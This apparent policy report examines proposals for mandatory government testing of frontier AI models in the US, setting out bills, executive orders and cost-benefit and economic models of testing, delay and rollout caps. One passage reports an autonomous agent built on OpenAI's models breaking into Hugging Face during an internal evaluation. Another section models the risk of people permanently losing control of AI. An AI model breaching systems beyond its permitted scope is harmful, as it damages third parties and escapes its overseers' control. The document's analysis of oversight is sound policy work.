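No U.S. federal law requires developers to have a frontier model tested before releasing it. Developers submit models for testing voluntarily, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to make testing compulsory. If one of those proposals became law, a federal agency would have to write detailed rules and justify them in a cost-benefit analysis. The main benefit would be a lower chance of catastrophe, and nobody can yet say how large that chance is.

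### The rules in December 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

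That section of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, so agencies can't use it as the legal basis for compulsory testing, though Congress could still require such testing. Officials completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The tests cover only hacking, so they would not apply to a model that was mediocre at cyberattacks but could help somebody engineer a biological virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers may decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside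 expert to catch mistakes.

The arrangement is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. Five leading developers had already agreed to give new models to the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). Also in June, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. At the White House on September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord promising audits and outside evaluations, which Trump called "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials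 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires the developer to publish a report on each new model by the time of release. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't test models or approve releases. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

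The European Union goes further and requires testing. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the European Commission can run its own evaluation and can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

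### Proposals for a mandate

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a simple testing requirement. MeriTalk reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10 and that it is now before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work in the NSA's place.

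Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed private verifier permanently. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model.

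Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, also relies on outside evaluators, but only a federal judge could order a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a "duty of care" for developers. The plan would have let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators had published no text when Stan (2026) described the plan in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

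OpenAI called in June for mandatory testing by CAISI. The proposal wouldn't let CAISI block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation ran past its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

| Proposal | Which models | Who tests | Time limit | What would stop a release | If the government does nothing |
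|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Those covered under Commerce Department rules | NSA | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations | Release allowed after the deadline |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Disputed; government auditors possible | None reported | A government judgement that the model is unsafe, open to challenge in court | Release allowed |
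| FRONTIER Act, July version | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | Suspension lasts 45 days on a preliminary finding, 90 on a full one | The commerce secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Release allowed |
| Anthropic's draft | The most powerful | Independent evaluators | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | A judge's order, based on a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Release allowed |
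| OpenAI's proposal | The most powerful | CAISI | A deadline for the evaluation | Nothing in the test itself | Release allowed |

All five allow release by default, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can demand a hearing at which the commerce secretary must justify a suspension.

How hard that would be depends on what the secretary has to prove. The median surveyed expert put the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic at 1.5% if an AI were as good as top virologists, which means at least 1,500 expected deaths a year. That chance would not qualify as an "imminent catastrophic risk" if a judge takes the phrase to require a catastrophe that will probably happen, but it may well qualify if the secretary only has to show that the risk is real and material. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and an imminent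 one as "present or impending", but gives no probability for either.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the standard for verifiers is that a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This cost-benefit test depends on the probability of a catastrophe, and nobody can defend an estimate of that. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes only if the yearly chance of disaster is below 1%. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether the chance is above or below 1%, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one. The bill has conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, but they can't supply the evidence needed to estimate the probability.

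Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the related complaint that the bill leaves the initial weighing of costs and benefits to companies with a strong incentive to release their models. This is a fair objection to any system in which the government steps in only after finding an imminent danger.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer, stricter proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release of an advanced model, which reverses the default. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, but its emergency powers would start almost immediately. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no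 longer overrides stricter state laws, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version.

The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. In July, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. A test required only before release would have come too late. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after the disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems, but it covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured tests.

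None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a mandate, its supporters would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him, which would require the votes of about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

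### The case against a mandate

Trump's main objection is that government review could make the United States lose its lead over China. In May he abandoned a draft order that would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). His administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. In September he said existing law gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

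The objection about China is stronger against an open-ended licence than against a 30-day review, which could partly overlap with a developer's preparations. Thune, the Republican majority leader, thinks Congress can guard against the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the race. Gottheimer also presents his bill as a way to win the race.

Critics also worry about a mandate's effect on competition. When OpenAI called for mandatory testing, The Decoder suspected both real concern and self-interest, because large companies can afford a government review more easily than small ones. Chinese developers that give their models away might have to leave the American market. These concerns could be a reason to exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act largely does, though their models aren't necessarily less dangerous.

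Government access also carries security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. Officials could also use a power to block releases against a company they dislike. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic four months before the government made it suspend its models. Whatever the reasons for the suspension, a rival that saw this might hesitate to criticize the administration. This is a good reason to have a judge decide whether to block a release, or to limit how long a block can last. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory testing, recommends that every block be temporary and reversible.

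Opponents can also argue, in cost-benefit terms, that if the leading developers already submit their models voluntarily, a mandate adds only the tests they would otherwise have skipped. Supporters then have to show that those tests matter, for instance because a company would withdraw just when it had something to hide. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by CGTN (2026), says voluntary frameworks are not enough and wants the government to be able to block systems that threaten national security.

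### How the government would review a testing rule

Suppose Congress passed a mandate and told the Commerce Department to write the rules. (Without a new statute the department probably wouldn't get that far. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for rules of great economic and political significance, and no existing law clearly authorizes compulsory testing of AI models.)

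Under a 1993 executive order, the department would have to estimate the costs and benefits of any rule with effects of $100 million or more a year. The benefits would include preventing a catastrophe through testing, and the costs would include losing the good a model would have done during a delay. The department would then send its draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that checks such analyses. After OIRA's review, the department would publish the proposal, take public comments, revise the rule and send it to OIRA again.

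OIRA normally has up to 90 days for each review, and the public usually gets about 60 days to comment. If both reviews and the comment period ran their full length, the process would take about 240 days, not counting the months needed to write the rule. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules, so the White House would have to review them faster or the rules would be late.

The 2025 order that restored the old Circular A-4 creates another obstacle. For each new rule, an agency must identify ten existing rules to repeal and offset the new rule's costs. Benefits don't count towards the offset, so even an accurate estimate of the catastrophes avoided wouldn't help the agency meet it. However, the order exempts rules about national security functions, and the department could argue that testing models for weapons-related abilities is such a function.

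Finally, a developer could sue. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means the agency ignored something important or failed to give a sensible explanation. They can also strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute.

### Could unquantified benefits sink the rule?

The worry is that the department could estimate the dollar cost of delays but not of a catastrophe that may never happen. Its analysis would then show a large cost but no dollar value for the benefit of preventing the catastrophe, and officials or judges would reject the rule.

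The instructions to agencies don't require this outcome. The 1993 order has agencies judge whether a rule's benefits "justify" its costs and recognizes that some of both are difficult to quantify. Circular A-4 suggests a break-even analysis for such cases. The border-document rule that LaTourrette and Willis studied took effect in 2009, although the government never established how many attacks it would prevent.

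OIRA also works for the president, so whether a rule passes its review depends heavily on what the president wants. Susan Dudley, a former head of the office, reported that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during its reviews. An administration that wanted a testing rule would probably accept a break-even analysis, and one that didn't could stop the rule however strong the analysis was. A weak estimate of the benefits is more likely to matter when officials support some kind of rule but have no firm view on the details. They might then raise the threshold so that fewer models need testing, or shorten the review.

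Courts have ruled both ways on whether agencies must quantify benefits that are hard to estimate. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld a rule meant partly to help prevent financial crises, although the agency had put no number on that benefit. The judges wrote that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, has suggested that even a $600 million rule against financial crises could survive without a figure for its benefits. In a 2008 fuel economy case, however, another appeals court faulted an agency for treating the benefit of lower carbon emissions as zero because estimates varied.

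The best precedent for the pessimists is *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), in which an appeals court overturned most of a ban on asbestos. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but not that they could make up for a large gap between quantified costs and benefits. Nearly all of a testing rule's benefit would be hard to quantify, so a court that followed this reasoning could strike the rule down.

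But the asbestos ruling depended on the law at the time, which told EPA to weigh costs and choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with a risk. The financial regulator only had to consider costs and benefits. So the worry is justified if Congress orders the department to show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs, but exaggerated if Congress asks only for a reasoned explanation. Even under the stricter statute, the department could improve its chances by replacing the blank with a range of estimates and a break-even probability.

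### How a statute can change the test

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement from the law on toxic chemicals and told EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. EPA now considers costs only when it chooses what to do about the risk. In 2024 it banned the one type of asbestos that American companies still used.

A testing statute could separate the questions in a similar way. If Congress required tests for models above a stated threshold, the department would have to defend only the details it chose, such as the testing procedure. A court couldn't strike down the basic requirement as too costly, because Congress would already have decided it was worth the cost.

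Congress could also base the government's powers on what a model can do, since that is what testers can best measure. The American AI Security Act comes close to this because it would have the NSA examine capabilities and make recommendations without first estimating the probability of an attack. The drawback is that the government would sometimes hold back models that nobody would have misused.

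If Congress prefers a standard based on risk, it needs to define its terms. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they would decide for themselves what "reasonable", "material" or "imminent" means. Similarly, in 1980 the Supreme Court overturned a limit on benzene in workplaces because the agency hadn't first found a "significant" risk. The lead opinion suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death might well be significant and that 1 in a billion clearly was not, but it left the wide range between them unresolved. Congress could set a figure for AI in advance, such as a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic. It would also have to say how strong the evidence for that figure must be, or the commerce secretary and the developer would each bring an expert to court to argue over the risk.

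## What would mandatory testing cost, and what would it have to prevent?

To do a break-even analysis of a testing rule, the Commerce Department would need to estimate the rule's cost and the loss it could prevent. Most of the cost would probably come from delay. The loss prevented depends on how bad the harm would be and on what people do when a test finds a problem.

### Costs and benefits

Running the tests is probably the cheapest part of mandatory testing. An older estimate for a set of evaluations was about $235,000. A controlled trial of whether a model helps people make a virus would cost more because it needs laboratories and volunteers, but even a few million dollars is small compared with the value of a frontier model.

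People who are waiting for a new model still have the old one, so during a delay they miss only the improvement. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year and its predecessor already brings $8.8 billion. A 30-day delay then costs about $100 million. Ignoring the predecessor would raise the estimate to $820 million. The cost falls if testers can work while the developer is preparing the release anyway, and doubles if the NSA takes the 30-day extension that the American AI Security Act would allow.

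Testers will sometimes report a danger that isn't there, and the government will then hold back a harmless model. At the same rate of loss, a 90-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act would cost $300 million.

A mandate can also reduce competition at home if small developers can't afford the process, and it can let foreign rivals catch up. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A rule about releases lets developers keep training their next model while they wait for a review. If they instead stopped all other work during each 30-day review, four to eight reviews would use up that lead.

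The government also needs enough skilled testers. All five of the main proposals allow a release by default, so a shortage of testers would mostly lead to untested releases rather than longer delays. An analyst should therefore count a shortage as a reduction in the benefit of testing.

The main benefit of a test is the harm it prevents by leading the developer to fix the model or the government to block it. Testers may also find weak safeguards that the developer can repair without holding the model back. Their findings can also help with later models, which developers often train by similar methods. Some developers already accept costs to get such information. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release.

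### What a test can change

A test has no value for a regulator's decision if the regulator would make the same decision whatever the result. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result instead of before.

Suppose a model would bring $2 billion of benefits but has some chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also do $10 billion of harm. Without a test, the regulator should allow the release if that chance is below 20%. At 10%, for example, allowing it is worth $1 billion on average. With a perfect test, the regulator could block the model if it was dangerous and allow it the other 90% of the time, which is worth $1.8 billion on average. The test is therefore worth $800 million.

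The table compares a perfect test with one that catches only half of dangerous models. Neither raises false alarms.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best decision without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $80 million | $40 million |
| 10% | Release | $800 million | $400 million |
| 20% | Either | $1.6 billion | $800 million |
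| 30% | Block | $1.4 billion | $200 million |
| 40% | Block | $1.2 billion | $0 |

Both tests are worth most at 20%, where the regulator has the least reason to prefer one decision to the other. In the last row, a model that passes the weaker test still has a 25% chance of being dangerous. The regulator would block it anyway, so the weaker test would be a waste of money.

An earlier version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), proves the general result. If B is a model's benefit and D its harm, then

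E[max(B − D, 0)] > max(E[B − D], 0).

The left side is the average result when the regulator sees the evidence first and then either releases the model or blocks it, with blocking worth zero. The right side is the result of choosing now. The left side is larger as long as the evidence could lead to either decision.

People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree on testing it. An expert who puts the chance of harm at 1% would release the model and one who puts it at 40% would block it, but both would gain from a perfect test that cost less than $80 million. They would disagree about the weaker test because it is useless to the second expert. Improving the tests could therefore do more to settle a dispute than asking the experts to refine their probabilities.

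The argument also holds only if somebody can act on the result. OpenAI's proposal would not let CAISI block a release, so the value of a CAISI test would depend on whether the developer, its customers or its insurers responded to the findings.

### An invented break-even example

The following figures are invented. Testing a model costs $1 million and the delay costs $100 million. The mandate prevents half of all harmful releases, and each harmful release does damage H, after subtracting any benefits that blocking the model would lose. If p is the probability that a given release would be harmful, the mandate breaks even when

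p × 0.5 × H = $101 million.

For a harm of $1 billion, p is about 20%. For $100 billion, it is about 0.2%.

A mandate would prevent half of the harmful releases only if three steps usually succeed. The testers must find the danger, someone must act on the finding, and the action must work, which it won't if attackers can simply use another model. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, the mandate prevents 51% of the harm. The analyst should also count only the benefits and costs that the mandate adds to those of voluntary testing. If voluntary tests already stop 40% of harmful releases and a mandate raises this to 50%, the mandate's benefit is the extra 10 percentage points.

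False alarms raise the threshold. If testers wrongly condemn a share f of harmless models and each mistake costs W, the mandate breaks even when

p × 0.5 × H = $101 million + (1 − p) × f × W.

| | H = $1 billion | H = $10 billion | H = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 20% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 10% false alarms, each costing $300 million | 25% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 10% false alarms, each costing $3 billion | 50% | 7.6% | 0.80% |

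Wrongly suspending a model for 90 days changes the break-even probability only slightly, but wrongly blocking one for years can more than double that probability. This supports Third Way's recommendation that every block be temporary and reversible, provided that the developer of a dangerous model can fix it in the time allowed.

Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. The starting case is a harm of $10 billion with no false alarms, where the break-even probability is 2%.

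| Input | Range tried | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the tests | $0.2 million to $10 million | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Share of harmless models wrongly blocked, at $3 billion each | 0 to 10% | 2.0% to 7.6% |
| Share of harmful releases prevented | 90% to 10% | 1.1% to 10% |
| Cost of delay | $10 million to $800 million | 0.2% to 16% |
| Size of the harm | $1 trillion to $1 billion | 0.02% to 20% |

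The answer depends most on the size of the harm, which changes it by a factor of a thousand, and next on the cost of delay. The price of the tests hardly matters, so a department would learn almost nothing about whether the rule was worthwhile by estimating testers' salaries.

At a VSL of $10 million, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does $1 trillion of harm, which gives a break-even probability of 1 in 5,000. The median expert in the biosecurity survey thought that AI as good as top virologists would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, about 60 times the break-even probability. Even if that estimate were 20 times too high, testing the first model with this ability would pay for itself. A later model with the same ability adds very little risk, so delaying it could easily cost more than it saves.

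This is a reason to separate the test from the delay. A $1 million test without any delay breaks even if the chance of a $1 trillion harm is 1 in 500,000, so the government could test every frontier model quickly and delay only those with a new dangerous ability.

### How much is the risk worth paying to reduce?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation for AI that might kill everyone. With the same VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP trying to avoid it.

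Jones imagines a person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best share to spend on reducing it, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the probability of extinction and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1%, a life worth 180 years of consumption and an η of only 0.01, the right side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

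Jones also solves a fuller version in which effectiveness and risk both change with spending. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. When Jones draws the inputs at random from wide ranges, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases, even with no value placed on future generations.

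The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and spending is ineffective. With the other baseline values unchanged, Jones's equations imply that the right amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%. So someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should spend nothing, while someone who puts it at 1% should spend almost a sixth of GDP. The result depends on a probability that nobody can defend and on an effectiveness that Jones assumed rather than measured.

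Jones said in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, enough for about 3,000 tests at $101 million each, including the delay. If Jones is roughly right, the expense of testing is a weak objection to a mandate. Supporters would still need to show that testing reduces the risk more per dollar than other measures, such as safety research.

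### Limited release before full release

Guerreiro and colleagues ask how a government should regulate a developer that expects less harm from its AI than the public does. They consider two periods. In the first, the developer can release the AI to everyone or only to a trial group. In the second, the developer or the government can use the trial results to decide whether to release the AI to everyone.

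The harm grows with the number of users and falls on everybody. Leaving aside the developer's own share of it, the rule for an immediate full release is

u ≥ N × h,

where u is what one more user gains, N is the number of people exposed and h is the harm the regulator expects that user to cause each of them. If the expected harm is greater than the gain, the regulator requires a trial. The best size for the trial depends on a ratio, Λ. Its numerator is the expected future gain from being able to release the AI if it turns out to be good. Its denominator is the expected net cost of exposing one more person now.

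Suppose a trial with 10% of the population would certainly reveal the harm, and a trial with 2.5% would have a 50% chance of revealing it. If Λ is 0.1, the best trial covers 2.5% of the population. If Λ is 0.05, it covers about 0.6%. Halving the value of the information relative to its cost reduces the best trial to a quarter of the size.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that linear taxes don't work well here, although economists usually prefer to tax harm. If the tax is due only after harm occurs, a developer who expects little harm also expects to pay little. Limits on liability make this worse, because the developer can ignore any damage it could never pay for. A tax based on expected harm has to be adjusted for the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower the bill. A required trial followed by government approval avoids this problem, because the regulator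 needs only its own estimate of the harm.

That estimate is still a probability-weighted average. Guerreiro and colleagues have removed the need to know what developers believe, but not the need to know how dangerous the AI is. Their trial, a limited release to ordinary users, is also better suited to detecting harms such as fraud or addictive design than bioterrorism. A trial group of vetted scientists would probably contain no terrorists, and one terrorist could do enormous damage even if the AI had few other users. For such dangers, testers have to check whether the AI has the harmful ability before anyone outside gets access.

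Guerreiro and colleagues find that if a release can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, a trial release is pointless and the regulator should simply approve or forbid. This makes testing inside the company or a government laboratory more important for open-weight models. They also leave out the fixed costs of a trial, which would make some AI systems worth neither testing nor releasing. In the earlier version, they let developers choose how novel to make their AI and found that testing and approval could not guarantee the best choice.

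### Waiting for evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that speeds up economic growth but may prove disastrous. Each sector of the economy can adopt it or keep the old one. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back.

Time without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Suppose people start with a 10% belief in a disaster that, if it is coming at all, has a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten quiet years the belief falls to about 4%, and after twenty to 1.5%. As people become more confident, it makes sense for more sectors to adopt the technology, slowly at first and then faster. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a sector should adopt it once

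gain today > μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current belief in a disaster, λ is its yearly arrival rate if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the discounted loss if it can't.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that sectors should adopt a new technology more cautiously if it grows faster. In an invented example, the new technology produces 50% more than the old one today, a disaster would do damage worth twice the new technology's output, and a sector has an even chance of being stuck with the new technology. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 5% and λ is again 10%. If the new technology grows by 3% a year, the sector should adopt it once μ is below about 9%. If it grows by 4%, the sector should wait until μ is below about 5.5%. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume the damage grows with the technology's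 power. Faster growth also moves more of the benefit into the distant future, where a short delay makes little difference.

This weakens the argument that a very promising technology is too valuable to delay, but only if its possible harm grows along with its benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. Much of the evidence about AI has come from use, so a delay without testing could teach very little. Under a mandate, testers would produce evidence during the delay. Where the government can't set a separate rule for every sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. A testing mandate could similarly restrict a model's help with virology, for example, and leave its other uses alone.

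### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) describe people learning about a technology both by using it more widely, which is risky because they can't undo the expansion, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. They look for a rule that works well even if the regulator doesn't know how a developer learns or exactly what it wants.

The regulator first works out how fast it would expand use of the technology if it ran the rollout, using only its own evidence. Suppose it would allow 1 million users in the first three months and 50 million in the next three if nothing bad turned up. This plan caps the developer's rollout, which may be slower but not faster, and the regulator revises the cap as it learns more.

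Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than the adaptive cap. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than follow its own plan. If the developer knows more and chooses to go more slowly, the public does at least as well as under that plan. The proof covers developers who gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the adaptive cap is the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later.

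This approach uses worst-case reasoning more carefully than applying maximin to everything. The regulator prepares for the worst developer but still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the technology is either beneficial at every scale or harmful at every scale, and they do not settle where the limits should be or who should set them.

A speed limit would require more than a single pass-or-fail test before release, because the limit should change as evidence comes in from wider use. The American AI Security Act would require a new review when a developer substantially modifies a model, but not when the number of users grows from a million to a hundred million. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), adds that the limit should change only when the regulator's beliefs do. A developer's confidence that its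 model is safe should therefore not affect the limit unless the developer can show the regulator why.

### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Gan examines two promises a government might want to make together. The first is to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe (here, people permanently losing control of AI). The second is to delay no advance by more than twelve months, so that a rival doesn't overtake. Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody knows.

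The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost all mental work in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe in that time. Gan caps the risk at about 4.9% a month for three companies combined. Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the risk 5.8 times. Even if a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the expected rate of progress, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus 12 more. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as expected, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

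Gan also describes a policy that does keep them if research is at least 69% as productive as expected. A company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. With research at 69% of expected productivity, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%. The company's customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. If the regulator can rule out lower-than-expected productivity, customers lose only 4.1% under a less restrictive version of the policy, which also leaves a risk of about 8%.

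The regulator therefore needs only a lower limit on the productivity of research, not a probability for each possible value. But Gan assumes that the danger of each AI system is known, and the ceiling works only if someone can measure that danger every month. Even with accurate measurements, the probability of a catastrophe would be 77% if the three companies' combined risk stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, although the simulated policies stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

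Gan's results also show how delay can backfire. In one version, a rule cuts the share of computing power used to develop stronger AI to 7.7%, which lengthens development by a year. If safety research turns out to be useless, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer. A mandate that only made developers wait would carry the same risk, especially if they kept using the untested model inside the company.

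Requiring more safety work may be better than requiring a delay. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues at full speed. In the same scenario, customers lose services worth about two months of the 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Taking the computing power from capability research instead would sacrifice less if the company couldn't quickly give customers the computing power freed when development ends.

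### Which probabilities a regulator would still need

| Economic analysis | Probabilities required | What the regulator need not know | Suggested form of mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | The risk of extinction and the effect of spending on it | The welfare of future generations | A large budget, if tests reduce the risk |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The regulator's own expected harm | What developers believe | A limited release, then approval |
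| Acemoglu and Lensman | The chance and timing of a disaster | Nothing | Restrictions on the most dangerous uses first |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A starting probability that the technology is dangerous | How developers learn and what they want | A cap on use that changes with the evidence |
| Gan | The danger of each AI system | The productivity of safety research, above a lower limit | A ceiling on risk that assessors check monthly |

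All five need some estimate of how dangerous the AI is. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's setting, a regulator who tried to avoid this last probability by preparing for the worst case here too might never approve a model. The worst case is that the technology is harmful at every scale, so the safest cap is zero until somebody proves otherwise, and tests can hardly ever prove that.

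## Can a contextual framework let cost-benefit analysis inform a testing mandate?

Congress could leave the testing of frontier models voluntary, require it without giving the government power to stop a release, or require it and give the government that power. An analyst can use a contextual framework of the kind Jones-Lee and Aven proposed to find out where the choice among these options depends on the probability of a catastrophe, but the framework can't supply that unknown probability.

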